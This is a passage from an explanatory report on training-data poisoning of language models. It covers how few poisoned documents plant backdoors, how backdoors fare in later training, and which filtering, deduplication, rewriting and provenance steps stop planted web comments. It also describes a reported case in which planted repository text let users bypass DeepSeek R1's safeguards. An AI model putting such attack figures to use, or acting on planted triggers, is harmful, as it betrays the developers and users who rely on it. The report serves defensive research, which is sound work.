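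Four batches is about 4,000 examples, so 250 is not always enough. In these experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. The researchers suspect that its success depends on how many separate times the model updates its parameters on poisoned text.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same language switch. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the results:

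success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, when *n* rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is best read as describing their runs.

### What a filter would have to achieve

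Olmo 3's final training mix held about 3.15 billion web documents, making it larger than any dataset that Souly and colleagues tested. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough to plant a backdoor in a dataset of that size, and that 100 would not. Suppose also that a developer's filter removes 99% of poisoned documents.

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Left after 99% removal | Removal rate needed to leave only 100 |
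|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The filter defeats an attack when 10,000 poisoned documents reach it, but not when 25,000 do. Those 25,000 documents would be about 0.0008% of the dataset, so a developer who worried only about poison above 0.1%, or more than three million documents, would see no reason to act. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned document.

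A stricter filter also raises more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, it would flag 315,000 clean documents in this dataset. The developer could discard everything flagged and lose little, but staff who wanted to confirm an attack would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among the false alarms.

The table treats every poisoned document as equally likely to be caught. But one attacker's documents teach the same behaviour and may resemble each other, so a filter could remove nearly all of them or none, depending on whether it recognises the pattern. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents on average may therefore still miss one kind entirely. Anyone testing a filter should report how many documents of each kind are left, as well as the percentage removed. The table also starts with the documents that reach the filter. An attacker would have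 to publish more than these numbers because, as Graf and colleagues stress, documents have to survive curation before they can do harm.

### How later training affects a backdoor

A backdoor can fade as a model continues to train on clean text. Once the backdoor in their language-switching models worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not establish why.

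Clean training also helped the attacker in one respect. Freshly poisoned models sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which a tester might notice. In one experiment, further clean training soon stopped these false activations, while the backdoor faded more slowly.

Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

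The researchers also tried training the language-switching models directly against the unwanted behaviour. They taught them to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This is encouraging for behaviours that developers already train against, but less so for behaviours they don't anticipate, because the researchers knew what the backdoor did when they chose the examples.

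The 2024 results are consistent with that distinction. Zhang and colleagues put their poisoned models through ordinary post-training. A backdoor meant to bypass safety training had no measurable effect on safety afterwards. Three other kinds of poison survived:

- a trigger that made the model produce nonsense
- a trigger that made it repeat private instructions
- a bias towards chosen products or false facts, with no trigger

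Post-training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests and probably few that bear on these three behaviours. Zhang and colleagues raise another possible explanation. Their models often produced incoherent text in response to the safety-bypass trigger, so the models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

The backdoor that makes a model write nonsense survived post-training even when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001% of the data. That is one million tokens, not far from the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues later used. Souly and colleagues did not put their own nonsense-writing models through post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

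Adding clean data can make poisoning worse. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with an instruction that passing the grading script was the only goal. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before fine-tuning. When the researchers added clean examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% on prompts that included the instruction.

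The proposed explanation is that clean examples show the model what is different about the poisoned ones. If every example contains the instruction, the model has no reason to connect it with the bad behaviour, but clean examples without the instruction provide that reason. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, and mixed the clean data with the poison instead of adding it later, so they do not overturn the earlier findings about continued clean training. They still give developers a reason to be careful about approving each dataset separately, since one that looks harmless when tested alone may have a different effect in the final mix.

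### More complex behaviour and larger models

Producing nonsense is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary piece of text, the largest model issued the attacker's command in response to 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

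To get these percentages, Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once. A model that issued the command on only 8% of attempts at every prompt would reach about the same score. They defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The backdoor became much weaker when Hu and colleagues used less poison. They tested lower amounts with a rare string as the trigger, which was less effective even at the full amount. In a single training run, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 20.0% at the full 0.1% poisoning rate to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced nonsense in the 2025 study. The two studies measured success differently and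 at different stages, but the comparison suggests that an attacker needs more poison for a complex action that has to survive post-training. All three of Hu and colleagues' models read the same amount of text, so the study does not show whether the number of documents needed for such an action stays constant as datasets grow.

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a leading commercial model. Nolan (2025) said in the *Fortune* report *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* that the finding covered the largest models on the market, but Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats their study as making attacks on training data more plausible, not as proof that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data. However,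 the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' study grew stronger with model size, so there is no good reason to assume that scale alone will protect a model.

### Arguments over publication

Souly and colleagues accepted that their result might encourage attackers. They published the paper but withheld the code and data. Their main argument for publishing is that an attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and a defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason.

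Anthropic also argues that knowing the number of documents needed is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen page into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer. The method was already public in the 2024 study, and developers who thought such attacks impossible would have had no reason to prepare for them. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* similarly describes releasing the work as a way to raise awareness and prompt others to protect their models.

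The objection is that the study makes an attack look easy. Anthropic calls writing 250 documents trivial compared with writing millions, and people who would never have tried to poison 0.1% of the web might try writing 250 documents. Moving second also helps defenders only if they look for poison. Graf and colleagues note that a developer who finds it after training may have to retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive.

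Poison Fountain, the campaign to feed faulty data to AI crawlers, began three months after the study appeared, but the timing is weak evidence for the objection. Futurism's report does not mention the study. It describes a project that offers an almost endless supply of buggy code and aims to spread it on a huge scale. That approach suits general damage, which depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, but a small, hidden backdoor would call for a different one.

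Withholding code has not become a rule. A year later, Hu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, released their code for a more dangerous behaviour. The case for publishing the 250-document result still seems stronger than the case against, because the attack was already known and the result mainly corrected defenders' false sense of safety, though the benefit depends on defenders acting on it.

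### Responses since October 2025

Most of the documented response is more research. Studies by Graf, Halder, Hu and Clarke, each with colleagues, all cite the 250-document result, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the last two. They explain much more about how poisoning works and where it might enter, but none offers a tested defence for pretraining data.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes a method that can identify the trait a poisoned dataset teaches without being told what to look for. The researchers developed it on datasets of one model's answers used to train another, and they have not shown that it works on the billions of documents used in pretraining.

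There is little evidence of change outside research. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the study, told Nolan that companies should treat data as manufacturers treat their supply chains, by checking sources, filtering more aggressively and testing harder after training. He also said that defenders should stop relying on the size of a dataset to protect them. This advice is sensible, but it came from the researchers and is not evidence that any company followed it. UK AISI urged others to act and advertised research jobs in its safeguards team, but its announcement included no money for poisoning defences. In its post, Anthropic called for better defences but did not describe any change to how it screens its own training data.

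It is hard to find a developer or public body that changed its procedures and cited this study as the reason, though some may have done so privately.

Without revealing their filters, developers could show whether a few hundred poisoned documents are enough at the scale of commercial models. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several levels of poisoning, and check which ones survive in the finished model. This would also give detection tools realistic targets. No developer appears to have published the results of such a test.

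## What filtering and deduplication remove

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect. The Olmo 3 team kept about 4% of the documents it started with in its web pool, and used roughly a third of those in the final mix. Any poison in the original pages had to pass through the same steps to reach the final mix.

If a filter removes poisoned and clean pages at the same rate, the share of poisoned pages in the dataset stays the same but their number falls. This helps somewhat against backdoors, which depend on the number, but an attacker can compensate by publishing more poisoned pages. A filter gives stronger protection only if it removes poisoned pages at a higher rate than clean ones.

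### The steps and their purposes

Dolma 3, the pretraining dataset for Olmo 3, is the best-documented example. The purposes and shares below come from Ettinger and colleagues. The last column is an inference from how each step works.

| Step | Purpose | Share removed | Poison it might remove by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Keep the readable text and drop menus and page code | Not counted in documents | Text in advertising frames |
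| Address blocklist | Drop spam and adult sites | 0.9% of the starting pool | Poison on sites already known for spam or malware |
| Length limits | Drop very short and very long pages | 40.4% of the starting pool | Pages with little on them except the planted text |
| Symbol limits | Drop pages with too few letters or digits | 22.1% of the starting pool | Strings of random characters |
| Repetition limits | Drop pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% of the starting pool | One phrase repeated many times on a page |
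| Line and sentence rules | Drop stock phrases such as "items in cart" and oddly formed sentences | 6.4% of the starting pool | Clumsy machine-made text |
| Language identification | Keep English | 2.4% of the starting pool | Poison in other languages |
| Exact deduplication | Drop identical copies | 67% of the remaining documents | One page published many times |
| Near-duplicate removal | Drop copies with small differences | 23% of the remaining documents | Many pages made from one template |
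| Repeated-passage removal | Cut headers, footers and other filler | 14% of the remaining text | Long passages pasted into many pages |
| Quality classifier | Favour useful, well-written text | The lowest-scoring 40% within each topic | Gibberish |

The blocklist looks most like a security measure. Dolma 3's list draws on one from an earlier dataset. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes that earlier list as about 4.6 million addresses from a list originally meant for universities. Only 42,445 of them are in the category for phishing and malware, while about 4.5 million are adult sites. A list like this protects people who visit a site, but a page that poisons a model may be harmless to them, so nobody would have a reason to report it.

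The quality classifier scores pages on how they are written. The Olmo team trained it to recognise text resembling explanations and conversations with chat assistants, using ordinary web pages as the poor examples. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the public FineWeb dataset, uses a different classifier. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained the classifier, a smaller model, to predict those ratings. None of the five criteria in their prompt covers factual accuracy. A clear, fluent page containing a false claim could score well on either classifier.

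A high score can increase the amount of poison in the training data, because Olmo 3's sampling would repeat a poisoned page up to seven times if the page scored among the best.

### How deduplication finds near-copies

Exact deduplication uses hashes, much like the download checks for image datasets. The pipeline computes a hash of each document's text and keeps one document for each value. Near-copies have different hashes, so developers compare the overlap in their wording instead. Penedo and colleagues describe the usual method, called MinHash, as they applied it to FineWeb:

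1. Split each document into overlapping runs of five words.
2. Apply 112 hash functions to every run, and keep the smallest value that each function produces. Two documents have the same smallest value for a given function with probability *s*, where *s* is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together.
3. Sort the 112 values into 14 groups of eight. If two documents match on all eight values in any group, treat them as duplicates.

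The chance of a match is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14

This gives 56% for documents with a similarity of 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85.

Deduplicating whole documents removes copied pages but misses short passages copied into different pages. If somebody posts the same 37-word comment under two unrelated 500-word articles, the pages share 33 of about 1,030 five-word runs, a similarity of 3%, and the chance of a match is practically zero. If somebody copies a whole page and changes only the headline, the similarity is close to 100% and the method almost always finds the copy.

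*Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier dataset in the same series, describes a step that removed 18.7% of paragraphs as exact repeats, typically text such as the byline under every article by one author. Such a step would also remove an identical comment pasted under many articles. Dolma 3's repeated-passage step looks for sequences of at least 500 bytes, a length that suits headers and footers. A developer looking for planted text would need a lower limit, which would also remove quotations and standard notices.

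The effect of deduplication also depends on which documents the pipeline compares. The Olmo team removed exact copies across the whole collection but looked for near-copies only within each of 32 separate parts. If 250 near-copies of a poisoned page were spread across those parts, up to 32 would remain. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor, so this step would be a useful defence against an attacker who relied on one template.

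FineWeb offers less protection here. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, which left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result scored hardly better than models trained without deduplication. In one crawl from 2013, the text this method kept was worse than the text it removed. They therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. But this means a poisoned page can enter the dataset again with every crawl for as long as it stays online.

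Developers also have to decide which copy to keep. FineWeb keeps one at random. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that ranks copies by source priority and document quality, and removes the lower-ranked one. If the priorities reflected trust, this rule would be better for security than Olmo 3's practice of keeping the newest near-copy.

### How often planted comments survive

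In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how much text planted in comments on other people's web pages gets through a pipeline like this. To avoid harming real websites, they copied pages from a December 2025 crawl, replaced existing comments in the copies with test text, and ran the copies through Dolma 3's extractor and filters.

Their measure is the inclusion probability, the chance that a piece of text placed on the web ends up in the final training dataset. They calculated it as a product of three probabilities:

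*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(extractor keeps the comment) × *P*(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Of the 181,857 pages scanned, 3.4% had comment sections. The extractor kept 71.9% of the test comments. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the pages that were left. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

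The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. For a comment already on a page, the chance of getting through is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so the pipeline removes about 96% of planted comments. That is a lot for a process designed for other purposes, but less than the 99% in the earlier example, where 250 of 25,000 poisoned documents still got through.

The filters seem to remove planted comments mainly because they would have removed the page anyway. Pages survived filtering 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with test comments, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. About 12% of the pages with test comments passed the rule-based and language filters, not far below the 15% of all documents that passed them when the Olmo team built Dolma 3.

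The researchers also had a language model repeatedly revise the planted text using feedback from the filters, but the revised text was not significantly more likely to survive. Knowing how the filters worked gave the simulated attacker little advantage, which weakens the case for keeping such filters secret, at least for this pipeline.

Adding deduplication of whole documents did not change how many poisoned comments survived. A comment is usually too small a part of its page to make two pages similar enough to count as duplicates.

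Graf and colleagues examined more than a million programmatic advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because a browser fills them only when it runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advertisements now appeared, but usually inside separate frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, and none of it came from an advertiser. Browsers isolate the frames for their own security reasons, but the isolation also blocks this route into the training data. The result does not cover sponsored articles or other advertising that a site's owner places directly.

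The comment estimate counts every page with a comment section, including those where a stranger cannot easily post. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, 23% had forms that accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites also have protection against automated posting that does not show in a saved page.

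Other pipelines could give higher or lower figures. Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's filters, and commercial crawlers may collect different pages. Extractors also differ. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) contrasts jusText, which focuses on full English sentences, with Trafilatura, which is designed to capture varied material, including comments. FineWeb's makers used Trafilatura and the Olmo team used Resiliparse, so the 71.9% figure may not apply to FineWeb.

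### What a defender gains by changing one stage

The estimate is a product, so halving any factor halves the total. The best place for a defence is therefore the stage where it can make a large reduction while discarding the smallest amount of good data.

| Change | Calculation | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 | 0.13% |
| Half of the sites with comments stop strangers from posting | 0.017 × 0.719 × 0.055 | 0.07% |
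| The quality filter passes half as many pages | 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.0275 | 0.07% |
| The extractor removes nine in ten of the comments it now keeps | 0.034 × 0.0719 × 0.055 | 0.013% |
| The developer drops all filters after extraction | 0.034 × 0.719 × 1 | 2.4% |

Removing comments at extraction is the most attractive change. A quality filter twice as strict would discard half of the pages that now pass, nearly all of them clean, and still leave half of the poison. Removing comments would affect only the 3.4% of pages that have them and leave the articles in place. The numbers are approximate because removing comments shortens a page, which might change whether it passes the later filters.

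Much of the software needed to remove comment sections already exists. Resiliparse's documentation lists a setting for whether comment sections count as main content, and Trafilatura's documentation shows how to leave comments out. The main drawback is losing useful discussion. The replies may be the reason a technical forum page is worth reading, so a developer might keep comments from well-moderated forums and remove them elsewhere. Extractors also have to recognise comment sections, which websites build in many ways.

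Graf and colleagues propose that developers use comment-aware extraction, give less weight to pages with open comment forms, and compare copies of the same page from different crawls to find newly added text. A pipeline that draws on 104 crawls already holds many of the copies needed, and a developer could compare them before deduplication removes the older ones. Ordinary pages also gain comments all the time, so the developer would still have to decide whether the new text is suspicious.

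Website owners can reduce the first factor by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post, and moderating repetitive comments. WordPress, a system for running websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could affect a large part of the web. However, site owners would have to do this work, and they are more likely to do it because they dislike spam than to protect somebody else's model.

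Graf and colleagues proposed all of these but did not measure how much poison a revised pipeline would remove or how models trained on its output would perform.

### Rewriting web text before training

Some developers use a language model to rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. They usually do this to improve the text, but rewriting also changes the exact wording that many backdoors depend on.

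Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

The fourth kind paired a trigger with harmful answers. The harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, and other triggers survived no more often. A model might still learn harmful behaviour from the rewritten text, but it would be unlikely to associate that behaviour with the trigger. Ordinary safety tests would be more likely to reveal the problem, because the behaviour would no longer depend on the trigger.

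Rewriting is more promising against backdoors than against false or biased claims. A good paraphrase keeps the original meaning, so it keeps planted claims along with true ones. To remove false claims, the rewriting model would also have to check facts, which is much harder.

Graf and colleagues measured what remained in the text but did not train models on the rewritten documents, so it is unclear whether the surviving 1% to 7% would be enough to plant a backdoor. Rewriting billions of pages is also expensive, and a developer who trains on the original documents alongside the rewritten ones loses the protection.

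### The effect of surviving comments after post-training

Graf and colleagues used their rival-company experiment to test whether comment-style poison would affect a model if it got through. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with small amounts of the biased text, then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. Models trained without that text did so a little over half the time.

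When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the preference rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. The larger models were trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more poisoned examples. This fits the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

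Post-training on clean conversations and safety examples removed much of the bias, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the preference was only 2.6 points higher than in a clean model.

This trend may not hold for much larger models, since the product bias that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted in 2024 survived post-training, and Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors grew stronger with model size. Post-training is therefore a poor substitute for removing poisoned data before training.

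### Why developers filter and deduplicate

The main filtering and deduplication techniques are older than the 2023 disclosure by Carlini and colleagues. Penedo and colleagues note that OpenAI used a quality classifier and MinHash deduplication on the data for GPT-3, a 2020 model. MinHash dates from 1997.

Developers' reasons for filtering and deduplication have also stayed much the same. *Dolma* justifies deduplication as a way to make training more efficient, as do Ettinger and colleagues for Olmo 3. Penedo and colleagues add that removing duplicates reduces how much a model memorises. They filter pages because gibberish and leftover menu text can make a model worse. Olmo 3's filters closely follow those in *DataComp-LM*, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) developed while looking for better language-model training sets. Graf and colleagues say that the filters in this family of datasets,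 including Dolma, FineWeb and DataComp-LM, were designed for low-quality or unnatural text and not specifically for adversarial text.

Developers are also unlikely to select a filter for stopping poison, because they judge filters by the test scores of models trained on the filtered data. To build FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models on different versions of the data and compared their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They began with over 50 measurements of the text, turned them into 16 candidate filters, and kept the three that raised scores most. A backdoor usually leaves such scores unchanged until its trigger appears, so a filter would not score higher for removing every backdoor. A developer could correct for this by planting harmless test documents and counting how many each candidate filter removes.

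*FLUX* (2026) compares versions of its pipeline by how much text they keep and how well the resulting models score. The full title of *CuraWeb* (2026) names quality, redundancy and diversity as its aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deduplication as a way to quickly remove exact and near duplicates at large scale.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) comes closest to giving a security reason for filtering. Its pipeline blocks "known malicious domains" and scores each document on qualities including factual accuracy and safety. Scoring accuracy could help against planted claims, which most quality filters ignore. But the report says the scoring is meant to ensure data quality, and it credits the strict filtering with making training more efficient. The blocklist is not a new response to poisoning either, since RefinedWeb's blocklist already had a category for phishing and malware.

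The earlier conclusion about Olmo 3's deduplication therefore applies more widely. Developers were already filtering and deduplicating training data before the disclosure, and they have continued for the same reasons.

Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for agreement between sites, but deduplication removes the extra copies that would show it. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that deduplication also discards a weak signal of quality, since good documents tend to have more copies. A pipeline could keep this information by recording how many sites carried each document before deleting the copies.

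Many developers inherit the filtering and deduplication choices made for existing datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Its makers relied on the quality filters of existing datasets, including FineWeb-Edu and the DataComp-LM baseline, and did no further deduplication. A page that passed both sets of filters could therefore appear twice. Because of this reuse, one improvement to a popular public dataset would reach many models whose makers never examine the web pages themselves.

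Dolma is a likely place for better comment filtering. Four of the five researchers who measured how often comments survive filtering, including Victoria Graf, are also Olmo 3 authors, so people who helped build the model and its data know that comments get through. If a later version of Dolma removed comments and cited their study, it would be a clear case of poisoning research changing a web-text pipeline.

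Other research may lead developers to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on unfiltered web text with models trained on several filtered versions, including the DataComp-LM baseline, which kept 2.1% of the original pool. With enough training, the unfiltered pool gave better results than any filtered version. The study measured ordinary performance, not resistance to poisoning. A developer who dropped the filters would also lose the protection they accidentally provide. Based on Graf and colleagues' figures, about 18 times as many planted comments would then reach the model.

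## Provenance records and what developers disclose about their data

Besides filtering documents by their wording, developers can keep provenance records, which show where each document came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Developers can use these records to exclude sources they distrust and to trace a poisoned document if they find one later.

### What a provenance record contains

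A full record for one web page might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The page's address | Finding other pages from the same site |
| Collection time | 3 March 2026, 14:05 | Finding other pages collected during an attack |
| Licence | The site's terms of use | Little direct use |
| Transformations | Text extracted with version 2 of a program, then passed by a quality filter | Finding the step that changed the page or let it through |
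| Hashes | SHA-256 of the page and of the extracted text | Detecting later changes |
| Signature | The crawling team's | Confirming who made the record |

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that developers record addresses and times for pretraining data and log every filter and modification. They also recommend recording which model wrote each machine-written sample, because a model can pick up a hidden trait from another model's innocent-looking output, especially if both started from the same base model. For data from outside contractors, they suggest chain-of-custody records, though they say suppliers still lack good ways to prove their data is intact.

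The licence field reflects a different concern, about licensing and attribution. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, documented problems with both across widely used datasets. The paper links missing records to failures of compliance, reproducibility and ethics.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes extending the record from the data to the finished model. A signed statement would list the dataset versions and their hashes, the sampling rules, the training code and the main settings, and tie them to the hash of the model file. The sampling rules matter because a pipeline may repeat some documents, as Olmo 3's did. An investigator who knew only that a page was in the dataset could not tell how many times the model was trained on it.

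Hashes take up little storage space; those for the web documents in Olmo 3's final mix would need about 100 gigabytes. Banerjee and Aarne also consider saving the model's parameters and the data it read at every training step, which would allow a much closer reconstruction, but they expect major storage problems. They add that many of their recommended measures slow developers' work, which discourages adoption.

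### Signing a dataset and checking it

Anyone who can alter a dataset may also be able to alter the hashes stored beside it. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a private key to produce a value from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

It would be slow to sign billions of documents one by one, so developers can combine their hashes into a single value. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a system of this kind for labelled sound recordings:

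1. The dataset's maker computes a hash for each sample *i*, covering its identifier, its label *y* and the hashes *h* of its sound file and of the features extracted from it:

   *ℓᵢ* = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ *yᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ*^wav ‖ *hᵢ*^feat)

The maker hashes the dataset's values together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last value is its root, *r*. Changing a single label changes *r*. The maker signs the output, and the team responsible for the next stage checks the signature before using it, then signs its own output. The training program recomputes *r* before loading any data and stops if the result does not match.

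The tree also allows a short proof that one document belongs to a dataset. For a dataset of *N* documents, the proof needs about log₂ *N* hashes. For Olmo 3's web documents, that is 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte, so an auditor could check a single page without downloading the whole dataset.

Much of the necessary software already exists. With in-toto, a system from 2019, whoever carries out a step in building a program signs a statement about it, and users can check that the expected steps produced the file they received. Sigstore, described in a 2022 paper, makes signing easier by linking short-lived keys to accounts people already have and recording the signatures in a public log. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes both as tools for securing software supply chains, and *Sentry* (2025) applies the same kind of signed statement to machine-learning models and datasets. Poisoning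 research has given people a new reason to use in-toto and Sigstore, though it did not prompt their development, which predates the 2023 disclosure.

### A public log of dataset versions

A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder with the maintainer's key, could sign two versions of a dataset and send a clean one to most users and a poisoned one to a single company. Both signatures would be valid, and nobody would notice unless the users compared their copies.

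Carlini and colleagues propose a defence modelled on certificate transparency, a system for checking the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs, where nobody can change or delete an entry. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in the site's name.

A dataset log would contain the address, caption and hash of every entry. If a maintainer sent one company a poisoned version and logged only the clean one, the company would find that its copy did not match the log. If the maintainer logged both versions, anyone could see which entries differed. The maintainer could still hide the attack by getting the log's operator to show different logs to different people, so independent observers would have to compare the logs they see.

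People could use the log to inspect the entries that differed between versions, though it would not show which version was poisoned. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the log would also help people find wrong captions and expired addresses over time. They recommend similar openness for snapshots and the programs that download datasets, since a tampered program could insert bad files for selected users.

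*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends logging dataset hashes before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the record afterwards. An auditor with access to the data could later confirm that it matches the logged hashes. Developers who keep their data private could publish only the root hash, which would not reveal the documents.

Carlini and colleagues offered the log as a longer-term idea, and named no maintainer that had set one up.

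### A poisoned page in a fully signed pipeline

Suppose an attacker posts a comment under a newspaper article, with a trigger phrase followed by nonsense. The page then passes through a pipeline in which everyone follows the rules:

1. A crawler copies the page on 3 March. The crawl's operator records the address, time and hash, and signs the record.
2. The developer checks the signature and extracts the text, including the comment. The developer records the version of the extraction program and the hash of the text, then signs again.
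3. The page passes the filters. The developer adds the results to the record, computes the root hash of the final dataset and signs it.
4. The training program recomputes the root hash, finds that it matches and starts training.

The dataset contains the poison even though every signature is valid and every entry is true. The poisoned comment was already on the page when the crawler arrived, so the first hash covers it. The signatures would have revealed any change an employee or intruder made to the text after the crawl, but they do not show that the text was harmless when it was collected.

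The source field could even make the page look safer than it is, because it identifies the newspaper and not the person who wrote the comment. A developer who accepted only reputable sites would include this page. To avoid that, the developer would need to record which parts of a page came from its publisher and which came from visitors, a distinction easily lost when the page is converted to plain text.

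Provenance records become useful once somebody discovers a backdoor's trigger phrase. The developer can search the stored data for the phrase, look up where the page containing it came from, and examine other pages from the same site and period. If another crawl copied the page before it was poisoned, the developer can replace the poisoned copy with the clean one. The records also show which models used the affected dataset, so the developer knows which ones to test.

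Provenance records may help find poison that a text search would miss. If a language model rewrote a poisoned page and dropped the trigger phrase, a log of transformations still links the new version to the original. Removing both versions from the dataset protects future models, but any model already trained on them still needs further training or replacement.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case where such records would help. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories on GitHub. According to their account, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. With good records, DeepSeek could confirm that the repositories were in its training data and check which other models had used them. Outsiders can only infer this from the model's behavior, which is weaker evidence.

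### Formats and standards

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. When somebody finds a flaw in one component, a company can use the list to see which of its products are affected. Both formats can also describe AI models and datasets. *Agentic process evidence* points out that the formats describe what a product contains but not the process that produced it.

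*TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival format for AI systems, examines how well existing formats would help trace poisoned data. SPDX can store a checksum for each file but has no structured way to track a dataset's versions and history. CycloneDX can list each revision as a separate component but has no systematic way to show how one revision led to the next or to link a dataset to a particular model. These criticisms come from a competing proposal, but an investigator in the newspaper example would need those missing links. Software companies use both formats widely, but that is not evidence that AI developers use them to track training data.

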